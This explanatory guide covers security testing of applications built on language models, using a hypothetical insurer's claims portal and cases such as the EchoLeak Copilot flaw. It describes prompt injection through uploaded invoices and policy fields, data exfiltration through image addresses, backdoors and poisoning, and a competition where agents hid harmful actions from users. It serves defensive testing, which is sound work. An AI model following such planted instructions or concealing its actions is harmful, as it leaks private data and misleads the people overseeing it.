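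In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Constantin (2026) summarises Wilson's advice, which is to give models read-only tools instead of general ones, make each request under the user's own limited identity, put a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and require human approval for anything hard to reverse. The checkpoint has to examine more than the tool's name. Fogel told Poireault that in some attacks, lists of approved commands made the attacker's work easier, because the agent already had permission to run the commands the attacker needed. At the portal, an attacker would want to use the approved policy lookup with the wrong customer's number.

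Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees that agents should have less freedom. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", directed at finding and repairing faults. He argues that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance, and organisations would do better to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. This is reasonable for work that can be undone, such as a change to unreleased code, but poor advice for the portal's payments and medical reports, because rapid detection does not recover the money or undo the disclosure of a diagnosis.

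A simpler check is whether an agent has all three properties that the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Meta's "rule of two" limits an agent to two of them in any session that runs without human approval. Fogel considers both useful for limiting damage but warns that researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

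The handler's assistant has access to private data and takes in untrusted content. It may also have the third property, a way to send data out, even though staff confirm every email. If its output can include an image from an outside website, the handler's browser will contact that site as soon as it displays the answer, and the image's address can carry data.

### Exposed context, poisoned data and runaway cost

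A model's hidden context includes its system prompt and the descriptions of its tools. Invicti reports that OWASP rates exposure of this context anywhere from informational to critical, because the main effect is to make other attacks easier. If the portal's tool descriptions leaked, a customer would learn that the policy lookup takes a customer number, and could write an invoice aimed at that tool. If the hidden context also contained a password, the leak would be serious even without a further attack.

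An attacker who poisons data alters what the model learns from or retrieves, so that its ordinary behaviour produces the wrong result without any instruction from the attacker. Suppose the insurer builds a library of closed claims for the assistant to consult when it judges whether a repair is overpriced. A dishonest garage that submits slightly inflated invoices for a year will shift the price the assistant treats as normal, and a filter for suspicious commands will not catch the invoices because they contain no commands.

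Poisoning during training can be harder to detect. Respan describes backdoors that leave a model working normally until a particular trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. Injected text can also last longer than one conversation. If an assistant saves notes, one planted sentence may affect every later session that uses them.

Most organisations do not train their own models, so poisoning is partly a supply-chain problem. They may get a model from one company, training data from another, and an adapter (a small file that changes a model's behaviour) from a public website. A model's documentation describes where it came from but does not prove it. Developers who download a model can check its digital signature or compare the file's fingerprint with a published one. The claims portal calls a supplier's model over the internet, so the insurer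 has no file to check and depends on the supplier's controls and its contract with the supplier.

An attacker can make an AI application use so many resources that it becomes unavailable, though sometimes the only harm is a higher bill. OWASP calls this unbounded consumption. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, because an agent calls the model repeatedly, queries other services and retries failed steps.

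Suppose an ordinary question to the portal's chat assistant triggers three model calls at 1p each, while a question designed to keep it searching triggers 100 longer calls at 5p each. The portal allows each customer 60 questions an hour. At that rate, ordinary questions would cost the insurer £1.80 an hour, while an attacker's questions would cost it £300 an hour, or £7,200 a day. The attacker would pay almost nothing and stay within the limit. A daily spending cap for each customer or a limit on the number of steps per question would stop this.

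### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft early in 2025 and published it that June. Microsoft gave it a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3, which is critical.

The attacker only had to email an employee. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question later that made it retrieve the email. The attack then crossed five boundaries.

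| Boundary | What should have happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | A filter for injected prompts blocks the message | The message read like instructions to a person and did not mention AI, so the filter passed it |
| Retrieval | An outsider's email stays apart from internal material | Copilot retrieved both for the same answer |
| The model | The email affects only what the model says about the email | The model followed its instructions and put internal data into a web address |
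| Output | Copilot removes links to outside websites | The filter missed links and images written in a less common format |
| The browser | The page loads images only from approved addresses | A Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch an outside address on request |

When Copilot displayed its answer, the employee's browser tried to load an image through the approved Microsoft service. The service forwarded the request, with the data in its address, to the attacker's server. The attacker could also write a long email covering many subjects, so that Copilot would retrieve it for more of the employee's questions.

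A rule like the portal's requirement that staff confirm every outgoing message would not have prevented the leak, because Copilot sent no email and did not ask the employee to approve anything. A tester who looked at the output filter or the list of approved addresses on its own might have rated that gap as minor. The severity came from combining the gaps, as it did with the portal's cover checker and password reset.

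Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the researchers published, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers, but did not explain in its advisory which boundaries it had changed. The missed link format and the forwarding service were faults in ordinary software, which Microsoft could correct completely. A better filter for incoming email would only have made the attack less likely to succeed, because nobody can list every way of phrasing an instruction. Blocking any one step was enough to stop EchoLeak, but anyone who finds another way to get data out of the application can still reuse the part of the attack that exploits the model.

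### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP published its third list of the main risks to applications built on language models in August 2026. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement, but OWASP (2026) said it had tested their votes for this one against real incidents. According to figures Wilson gave ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classification showed that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort into categories.

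| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

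The votes made up three-quarters of each risk's score and the incidents one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted the incidents to move risks up or down the ranking, but did not want one unusual year to overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The rankings by votes and by incidents were close for sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. They differed most for misinformation, meaning false but credible output that a person or another program acts on, which ranked near the bottom by votes but near the top by incidents.

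Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks end up in a public database. Invicti reports that the OWASP document calls this a "defense effect".

Defences could plausibly explain the low count of injection incidents, but the count can't confirm this, because it would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with OWASP's other advice, which tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences. Wilson says that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, defences inside the model are unlikely to be the reason so few incidents are recorded. Limits on what the model can do might have prevented much of the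 harm, but the rise of excessive agency suggests that many organisations lack those limits. Invicti also describes instructions hidden in images and audio as a mostly undefended route. If defence were the main reason for the low count, that route should have produced many incidents by now.

Practitioners may overrate prompt injection, because researchers demonstrate it often and vividly and people tend to worry about what they work on. Some also have a commercial interest. Constantin notes that Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and several security companies sponsor the OWASP project. Such interests do not show that the ranking is wrong, however, and many of the same people stood to gain from a high rank for whichever risk their product addresses.

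A third explanation, which may account for more of the gap than either of the others, is how incidents are reported and classified. Prompt injection is a way into a system, while sensitive information disclosure is a result. Eric describes a similar distinction in a diagram from OWASP's document, which puts ways in on the outside, risks that make an attack worse in the middle, and final effects at the centre. EchoLeak belongs under both injection and disclosure. If public reports described the leaked data more fully than the cause, and the classifiers gave each incident only one category, the classifiers would have counted many injections as disclosures.

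Some risks are also more likely than others to appear in the databases. A flaw in the insurer's assistant, like other flaws in the insurer's own code, would normally be missing from public vulnerability databases. Misinformation can happen whenever someone uses a model, even without an attacker, and an invented legal citation in a court document is easy to report as news. But a planted invoice that changed one account number might be mistaken for ordinary fraud without anyone examining the assistant.

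OWASP's list of web application risks relies more on data from tested applications than the AI list does, and it ranks well-defended risks differently. Injection, which includes SQL injection, ranked first in 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025, by which time many development frameworks used parameterised queries by default. A risk should fall as defences improve if the list ranks what still goes wrong, but it can reasonably stay at the top if the list ranks what would go wrong without constant effort. The AI list mixes these two criteria, so its order is a poor basis for deciding which of two findings to fix first.

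OWASP's incident figures would be better evidence if they compared organisations that defend against injection with similar ones that don't, or if they counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones. They are reasonable grounds for doubting that injection is the most common cause of harm today. They are much less useful for judging the risk to the claims portal, where anyone who buys a policy can upload an invoice and a successful attack could expose medical reports or redirect a payment.

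## How an application with an AI component is tested

An application with an AI component still needs every stage of a conventional test. The tester also gets permission from the model's supplier, sets up a copy of the application with marked dummy data, and lists everything the model reads and every action it can take. The tester then tests the permission checks as if an attacker already controlled the model. After that, the tester tries injection attacks at each input, checks every place the output goes, and tests the limits on cost and volume.

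### Two guides from OWASP

OWASP released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's article *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* from the testing company SecureLayer7. OWASP divides the guide's 32 tests into four layers.

| Layer | Tests | Examples | Use at the claims portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, limits on an agent's behaviour | Most of the work |
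| Model | 7 | Poisoned training data, working out whether a record was in the training data | Little, because the supplier holds the model |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering in the supply chain, exhausted resources, tools that exceed their boundaries | The lookup and payment tools, and spending limits |
| Data | 5 | Leaks while the system is running, collecting more data than necessary | Which customer data the portal sends to the supplier |

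Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* explains that the tester defines an objective for each test, carries out the test, interprets the response and recommends a fix. Srivastava says the guide doesn't replace ordinary web testing, and that a system that passes the guide's tests can still have unknown risks. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work.

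The other guide, the testing chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, recommends combining AI tests with conventional ones, because the software that offers tools to a model may itself be open to SQL injection or server-side request forgery. Testers should decide in advance which parts to test and how deeply, then report whatever they left out, because in OWASP's words "coverage gaps are findings". If nobody tests the photographs that customers upload, the insurer's report should list that gap as an open question alongside the flaws.

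### Security tests and content tests

Companies that train models red-team them to see whether they will give users harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. A security tester instead checks what an attacker can read, change or disrupt through the application. A polite, accurate email that contains another customer's policy details would pass most content tests, but it is a serious security failure.

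*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a team at Microsoft that does both kinds of work. It reports that harmful content is harder to assess than conventional vulnerabilities, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and rate. When a prompt produces harmful content, the team may not know why it worked or how likely it is to work again, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Prompt injection is hard to assess for some of the same reasons, although the harm is clearer when it leaks another person's record.

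A chatbot can also reply badly when nobody is attacking it. Microsoft's team has played a distressed user in long conversations with chatbots, and is working with experts in psychology and medicine on how to judge the replies. Some people who use the insurer's chat will have been badly hurt in accidents, so the insurer should commission a similar test from someone other than a penetration tester.

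The insurer learns little about the portal from the supplier's own red-teaming, because the supplier has never seen the lookup tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks developed against a model alone may not work on a finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's other parts will miss important flaws. The OWASP AI Testing Guide includes tests for toxic output and bias as well as for injection, so a buyer who orders "the OWASP AI tests" should say which ones.

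### Permission from the model's supplier

A supplier's terms may restrict attacks on its model, even by a paying customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but its *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their own applications. A developer could read these as permission to test the application but not the model's refusals. An injection test may involve both, so the insurer should describe the planned tests to its supplier, ask whether they are allowed, and get the answer in writing.

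Companies that reach a model through an intermediary may need more than one permission to test it. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many suppliers' models, does not allow red teaming without prior approval. Its *Red Teaming* explicitly applies this rule to prompt injection and lists bans and restricted access among the penalties. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers attack resources in their own accounts without asking, but its *Penetration testing* guidance forbids security assessments of AWS services themselves. According to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, customers of Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models, must also follow each model supplier's policy. The usual permission to test a cloud server therefore doesn't settle whether the insurer may test the model.

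The tester should also use a separate account with the supplier. If the supplier's abuse detection suspended the account that the live portal uses, all 80 handlers would lose the assistant.

### A copy with marked data

When an agent obeys a planted instruction during a test, it takes real actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. It may also save the instruction in its memory and act on it later while serving a real user. For these reasons, AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends testing a separate copy of the agent with its own memory, tools and credentials. Stand-ins can replace outside services when the test doesn't need the real ones.

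The copy of the portal would need a fake bank connection that records payment proposals and a mailbox that catches every email. It would also need a web server that the tester controls, to detect the kind of outgoing request that EchoLeak used. Everything else should match the live portal, including the model version, the system prompt, the tools' permissions and any filters. A test that sends text directly to the model would skip the filters and might report an attack that the live portal blocks.

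The tester then puts a different unusual phrase in each of the invented customers' records, as in the test of the changed claim number. A script searches every screen, email, tool call and log for these phrases. If the phrase from customer B's medical report appears in an email to customer A, the tester knows which of B's records leaked.

A model can leak a record without repeating the phrase, for example by summarising the record. The tester might therefore also give B's policy an unusual excess, such as £317, which a summary is more likely to include. Finding either marker proves a leak. If neither appears, a leak is less likely but still possible.

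### What the model reads and what it can do

Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the possible real-world harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. At the portal, the worst outcomes are a payment to the wrong account and the disclosure of someone's medical report. To find how an attacker could cause them, the tester lists the text that reaches the model and who can write it.

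| What the model reads | Who can write it | Which assistant reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | The customer | Customer's chat |
| Description of the accident | The customer | Both |
| Invoices and medical reports | The customer, a garage or a clinic | Both |
| Photographs, including any words in them | The customer | Both |
| Policy record from the lookup tool | The insurer, but customers can edit their own address | Handler's workspace |
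| The handler's question | The handler, who may paste in a customer's email | Handler's workspace |

A customer can get text to the handler's assistant by typing an instruction into the address field of the policy record. The record is easy to overlook because it comes from the insurer's own database.

The list of what the handler's assistant can do is shorter, but the tester should still get it from the code or the tool definitions rather than from a developer, who may have forgotten a tool that somebody added for a trial.

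### Tool calls without the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that developers must assume a model will produce arbitrary output if it receives untrusted input. A tester can apply this assumption without running the model, by writing the tool calls that a completely misled model might make and sending them to the software that is supposed to check them.

| Session | Tool call | Required result |
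|---|---|---|
| Handler with A's claim open | Look up A's policy | The portal returns it |
| Handler with A's claim open | Look up B's policy | The portal refuses |
| Handler with A's claim open | Propose £5,001 to the garage | The portal refuses |
| Handler with A's claim open | Propose £640 to an account that is not on file | The portal warns the handler |
| Handler with A's claim open | Send an email that nobody has confirmed | The portal refuses |
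| Customer A's chat | Propose any payment | The portal refuses |

The first call is legitimate. OWASP advises testers to confirm that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them, because a broken lookup tool would also fail to return B's policy.

Ordinary software decides all these results, so they should be the same every time. The tester doesn't have to find wording that manipulates the model, and the insurer can rerun the calls automatically after each release. A failure here is also more informative than a successful injection, because it applies to every way of manipulating the model, including ones not yet discovered.

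The tester can also assume that the attacker has the assistant's credentials. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, includes a test that starts with a deliberately compromised agent and checks which connected systems its credentials give access to. In the portal's case, the tester would log in to the database with the lookup tool's account and find all 50,000 policies.

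If the insurer built a searchable index of claims, the tester would query it directly as two handlers and compare the results with the claims assigned to each handler. OWASP also recommends deleting or restricting a document and then checking the index again, because a medical report that the insurer has removed from a claim may still be in the index or in a stored copy of earlier search results.

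### Injection at each input

Injection tests show whether an outsider can cause the tool calls or outputs that the tester has been sending by hand. For each input, the tester needs a harmful goal and a condition that shows whether the attack reached it. Where possible, the condition should be based on the model's actions. A model may make the tool call and then generate a reply to the handler saying that it ignored a suspicious request, so a script that read only the reply would wrongly record the attack as failed.

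| Attacker's goal | The test succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Read another customer's policy | The lookup tool returns a record with B's marker |
| Send one customer's data to another | A draft email to A contains B's marker |
| Redirect a payment | A proposal contains the account number that the tester planted |
| Send data out through the browser | The tester's web server receives a request |

The tester should use the same route as an attacker, which for an invoice means uploading it through the customer's page. OWASP separates this test into two steps. The tester first confirms that the planted text reaches the model, then checks whether the model acts on it. If the portal's text-extraction software drops white letters, the attack will fail, but the tester won't have learned how the model would have responded.

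OWASP suggests starting from a collection of known attacks, adapting them to the application and adding variations in wording, encoding and format. Testers need to try long conversations as well as single messages in chat, because a model that at first refuses a request may comply when the tester works up to it in ten small steps. Model output varies from run to run, so testers need to repeat each test.

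The handler's assistant reads five of the inputs in the portal's list. Testing each input with four goals, five wordings per goal and ten runs per wording takes 1,000 runs. At 30 seconds per run, a script could finish them overnight, in a little over eight hours.

The tester should include ordinary documents among the malicious ones, because a defence can pass every injection test by blocking too much. A filter that rejected 5% of ordinary documents would stop about 50 of the 1,000 that customers upload each week, and the insurer would soon switch it off.

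Running only known attacks is not enough to test an application with an AI component. Jannawar (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, collected 279 prompts from competitions and published research and tried them on three test systems. Some systems resisted all of them. A program then altered the prompts in rounds, each time building on the most promising versions, and got past every system in three to five rounds. Jannawar built the test systems for this master's thesis, so attacks may not succeed as quickly against commercial products. Still, a supplier's report that an assistant resisted several hundred standard attacks is evidence only of how it handles attackers who don't adapt their prompts.

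### Where the output goes

The assistant's text goes to the handler's screen, into emails and payment forms, and to the lookup tool. For each destination, the tester checks that the receiving software treats the text as data. On the screen, harmless formatting code should appear as plain characters, and an image address should not make the browser contact an outside site.

The tester can also run these tests without the model by replacing its reply with prepared text and watching what the browser does. This takes minutes, whereas getting the model to produce exactly the right characters might take days and would prove little more.

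Staff who confirm payments are also a control. OWASP suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusion or a long run of approvals can get a bad request past human reviewers. At the portal, the tester might put one changed account number among 40 ordinary proposals in the test copy and see whether a handler notices. The portal's rules of engagement might forbid deceiving staff, so the insurer would have to agree to this test specifically. The test should assess the payment screen rather than the individual handler, because people who fear blame will be unusually careful while being tested.

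### Cost and volume

The attack on the chat assistant could cost the insurer £7,200 a day, so spending needs a limit. To test the limit cheaply, the insurer sets the daily spending cap on the test copy to £1, and the tester asks expensive questions until the portal stops answering. The tester then checks that only the customer account used to ask them has lost access, because a cap shared by all 50,000 customers would let one attacker turn the assistant off for everyone.

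An attacker can also stay below each limit and spread the requests over weeks. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends monitoring for attacks that unfold over time. The tester can send a slow series of suspicious requests, then ask the insurer's staff what they saw.

The same session is a good time to make the tools fail. If the policy lookup returns an error, the assistant should tell the handler that it doesn't know whether the policy covers the repair, rather than retry forever or invent an answer.

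### The engagement at the claims portal

Suppose the insurer has bought ten days of conventional testing and adds six days for the assistant.

| Work | Tester's time | What a script can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of inputs, tools and harms | 1 day | List the tools in the code | Decide which harms matter and how an attacker would cause them |
| Test copy and markers | 1 day | Create invented customers | Check that the copy matches the live portal |
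| Direct tool calls | Half a day | Send every call and compare the results | Agree the required results with the insurer |
| Injection | 2 days | Vary and repeat attacks, search for markers | Design attacks for this portal, follow up odd results |
| Output, cost and volume | 1 day | Check formatting, images and caps | Judge whether an email would mislead its reader |
| Report | Half a day | Collect the records | Rate the harm and state what remains untested |

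Microsoft's team uses PyRIT, its own open-source tool, to generate prompts, run attacks and score the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the tool has moved the team from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation, though people still set priorities and design attacks on whole systems. They also find that models judge other models' output well in simple cases, such as hate speech, but less reliably in medicine and cybersecurity. Jannawar's automated judge agreed with two security professionals on 94.5% of 91 sampled results, but deciding whether a prompt got a forbidden answer is easier than deciding whether a summary of a medical report is dangerously wrong.

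Testing tools also have limits. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, PyRIT does not natively model an agent's permissions or tool execution. The portal's tester would have to connect PyRIT to the tool logs; otherwise, PyRIT would evaluate only the assistant's replies.

The direct tool calls produce the first serious result. With A's claim open, the tester sends a lookup for B's policy using B's customer number, and the portal correctly ignores the number and returns A's policy. When the tester repeats the call in the same conversation, the portal returns B's policy, because the developers had written separate code for follow-up lookups that uses whatever customer number the model supplies.

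The tester now knows that a misled model could fetch any of the 50,000 policies. To find out whether a customer could cause this, the tester logs in as A and uploads a repair invoice containing a request for whoever handles the claim to consult a second policy. The request includes B's customer number. Customer numbers are sequential, so a real attacker could guess one. The tester then logs in as a handler, opens claim 1042 and asks the model whether the policy covers the repair. The tester does this 20 times, each in a new conversation.

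| Stage | What the tester looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's input | The planted passage | Present in 20 of 20 runs |
| Tool call | A request for B's policy | 7 of 20 runs |
| Lookup | B's policy, with its marker | Returned in all 7 |
| Draft email to A | B's marker | Present in 4 of the 7 |

The report should give two success rates because there are two harms. In 35% of the runs, the assistant obtained a policy the handler had no right to see. In 20% of the runs, it also put B's details into an email addressed to A. Both rates are only rough estimates because there were just twenty runs. The report should also say that a handler would still have to confirm the email, though handlers who trust the assistant may not read every line.

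The direct call alone proved the flaw. The injection test showed that any customer could exploit it without the handler doing anything unusual, which affects the severity rating. The report entry cites AITG-APP-02 (indirect prompt injection) and AITG-INF-03 (tools that exceed their boundaries) from the AI Testing Guide. It also lists what the six days did not cover, including medical reports in languages other than English and the data the supplier used to train the model.

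### Two repairs

The developers could spend five minutes adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the assistant to look up only the policy for the open claim and to ignore instructions in documents. Or they could change the follow-up code so that the portal takes the customer's identity from the open claim and ignores any number from the model. Suppose the tester retests each repair separately, running the original invoice and five other wordings of the planted passage four times each.

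| Test | Before repair | Instructions reworded | Permission enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original invoice: portal returned B's policy | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Other wordings: portal returned B's policy | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All invoices: assistant asked for B's policy | 13 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Direct follow-up call for B's policy | Returned | Returned | Refused |

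A tester who repeated only the original invoice would have passed both repairs. The other wordings show the difference between the repairs, and the direct call makes it obvious. The new instructions made the assistant less likely to request B's policy, but the portal still returns it to any model that requests it.

After the second repair, the assistant is still misled as often as before, but that no longer matters for this finding, and a reviewer can see why by reading the changed code. Microsoft similarly warns that fixes for individual agent failures often create brittle logic that doesn't carry over to new situations. It recommends turning each requirement into a test that developers can run repeatedly, and the direct call is already such a test.

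Enforcing the permission can block legitimate work. If two of the insurer's customers collide, the handler may have a good reason to consult both policies, but the repaired portal will not allow it. The developers should let handlers link a second policy to the claim and restrict the lookup tool to linked policies. The model must not be able to create the link.

The second repair does not stop an invoice from supplying a false account number or distorting the summary. The insurer should therefore keep the better instructions, which make these attacks less likely to work, but should not treat them as enough to close the finding. It should also limit the permissions of the lookup tool's database account, as a design reviewer would have advised.

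### What testers have found in practice

By October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The main lesson for security testers is that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones. Some attacks developed by researchers use a model's internal calculations to find the most effective input, but they need access that most commercial products don't give. The Microsoft team got further with handwritten prompts and combinations of weaknesses. In one operation, it used prompts in a less common language to identify a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions, and the script extracted users' private data.

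The team also found an old flaw that a tester who concentrated on the model would have missed. A product that processed video with AI used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, so an attacker could upload a crafted file and make the server send requests to internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

These are lessons from experience, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often each kind of attack succeeded. Microsoft tested its own products and chose which cases to publish. The work predates most of today's agents, but its advice to test the whole system has become more relevant as models have gained more tools.

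In 2025, the risk consultancy Kroll completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI. According to Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), its testers frequently found prompt injection. In one case, which closely resembles the claims portal, a retailer's application read photographs of receipts and either issued a refund or sent the request to a person for review. The testers placed text over the image, which made the application approve the refund immediately.

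In another case, the testers got past an online pharmacy's filter for suspicious prompts and made the assistant give inaccurate information about medicines. They also found that a health insurance application could produce a personalised guide containing malicious code, which could have exposed health data. Kroll sells this kind of testing and doesn't name the clients or say how many assessments found nothing serious. The cases are good evidence that such attacks work on commercial systems, but they don't show how common the flaws are.

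The *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (Cyentia Institute, 2026) covers more than 16,500 penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cyentia produced it with Cobalt, which sells penetration tests.

| Measure | AI and language model tests | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rated high risk | 32% | 12% across all tests |
| High-risk findings repaired | 38% | 21% for AI tests a year earlier |

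AI tests have the lowest repair rate for serious flaws of any type of test. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives a rate of 38.4% for AI, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It also gives a ratio of two serious AI flaws left open for every one repaired, but a 38.4% repair rate works out to about 1.6.

Prompt injection made up 37.6% of the AI findings. In earlier data, described in Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*, it made up 11.5%, and SQL injection was the most common finding at nearly 20%. The applications, the tests, or both may have changed. A test of the assistant alone will produce more prompt injection findings and fewer database flaws than a test of the whole application.

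The comparison of risk has similar problems. The 32% is a share of findings, so it doesn't show that AI applications have more serious flaws in total. Testers may report fewer minor flaws when they examine a model. All the tests were for Cobalt's clients, who are not a random sample of organisations. They may take more care than most, or they may pay for an AI test only when an application already worries them, and these two possibilities would bias the result in opposite directions. Cyentia analysed the data independently, which gives some protection against selective reporting, but all the data came from Cobalt's clients and testers.

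Cobalt's commercial interest is clearest in its advice, which recommends continuous testing and expert testers, both of which it sells. Its survey found that 78% of security teams had seen automated tools miss vulnerabilities, but nearly every experienced team has probably seen this happen with any method it has used.

The median time to repair a serious AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt argues that this is a good sign, because organisations that used to fix only the easy flaws have moved on to harder ones. The higher repair rate fits that explanation, but the figures would look much the same if teams had become slower at everything. Some findings may also still be open because they are recent, since AI tests became common only in the last few years of the period.

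Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low repair rate largely to faults inside models, which clients often cannot fix themselves. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, he advises clients to block models' access to data rather than wait for suppliers. The advice is sound, but it partly undermines his explanation, because clients can take this step themselves. The insurer could have recorded the lookup finding as a fault in its supplier's model and left it open for years, even though the repair was a small change to its own code.

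## Findings that succeed only some of the time

The planted invoice in the portal test made the assistant fetch another customer's policy in 7 of 20 runs. The SQL injection on the report screen works every time until someone changes the code. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random, so the same invoice can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth.

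Testers describe a finding that succeeds only some of the time by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated harmful result. The meaning of this rate depends on what the tester counted as an attempt and as a success.

### What counts as a success

A tester can count successes at any of the several stages an injection passes through. At the portal, the tester tried six wordings of the planted passage, 40 runs in all, before and after the developers made the portal enforce the permission.

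| What the tester counts | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted action: the assistant asks for B's policy | 13 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Completed action: the portal returns B's policy | 13 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Data about to leave: B's details are in a draft email to A | 4 of 20 (original invoice only) | None, because the assistant never receives B's policy |

The repair worked completely by the second count, even though it did not improve the first. The first count is still useful because it shows how easily an invoice misleads the model, which will matter if the insurer gives the assistant another tool. But if a report gives only "attack success rate: 35%", readers can't tell whether it describes the portal before or after the repair.

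Published tests differ in the same way. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) records a success when the attacker's target text appears in a tool call that would send an email, delete a file or take a similar action. This counts attempted actions, which a permission check might still stop in a real application. According to *AutoPI* (2026), agent benchmarks usually determine success with a program that checks either the tool calls or the state of the simulated environment afterwards. Some also use a language model to judge goals that a program cannot check.

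Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, used a stricter definition of success in *Your AI agent can be compromised*. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no trace of it in its reply to the user, so the success rates are lower than a count of all harmful actions would give. The competition drew 464 participants, who made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Concealment matters at the portal too, since a handler who reads that the assistant consulted a stranger's policy is unlikely to send the email.

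Searching for a marker is the easiest way to detect a successful attack, but it can mislead. Eric (2026), in *第二週回顧*, tested a small program that summarised a public event notice. The program also gave the model a confidential note containing a secret phrase and three facts about a policy. Most of the attacks told the model to reveal the note and to include a particular attack phrase in its answer. In one run of a three-message attack, the model repeated the attack phrase but wrote that it could not disclose the information where the leaked data should have gone. A script that searched only for the attack phrase would have recorded this refusal as a leak.

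Before the experiment, Eric chose four measures: whether the model finished its normal task, whether the attack phrase appeared, whether the secret phrase appeared, and whether a person reading the answer judged that the attack had worked. In five attempts at the three-message attack, the attack phrase appeared once, the secret phrase never appeared, and the reader never judged that the attack had worked. Eric left the one in five unchanged because the phrase had appeared, and he reported the other results beside it. If he had changed the count after seeing the answer, nobody else could have reproduced it.

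This is why the portal's tester looks for the planted account number only in payment proposals. A search of the whole screen would also find it in a warning that quotes the number to the handler. The marker in B's policy is safer because the assistant can get it only from B's record, not from the invoice.

### Few trials, many attempts

Seven successes in 20 runs is a rate of 35%, but 20 runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, by the exact method, is about 15% to 59%. For the four draft emails in 20 runs, it is about 6% to 44%. Eric's strongest attack, which presented the disclosure as fiction, worked in three of five attempts, with an interval of about 15% to 95%. Eric warns against calling that a 60% success rate.

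A vulnerability may also exist when every trial fails. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 trials the bound is about 1%, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Testers often approximate the bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. At a true success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

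| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The first row could have misled the portal's developers. After they reworded the system prompt, the original invoice failed in all 20 attempts, which ruled out only success rates above about 14%. An attacker would also not find 100 attempts many, because customers upload about 1,000 documents a week and 100 more, spread over a month and several accounts, would hardly stand out.

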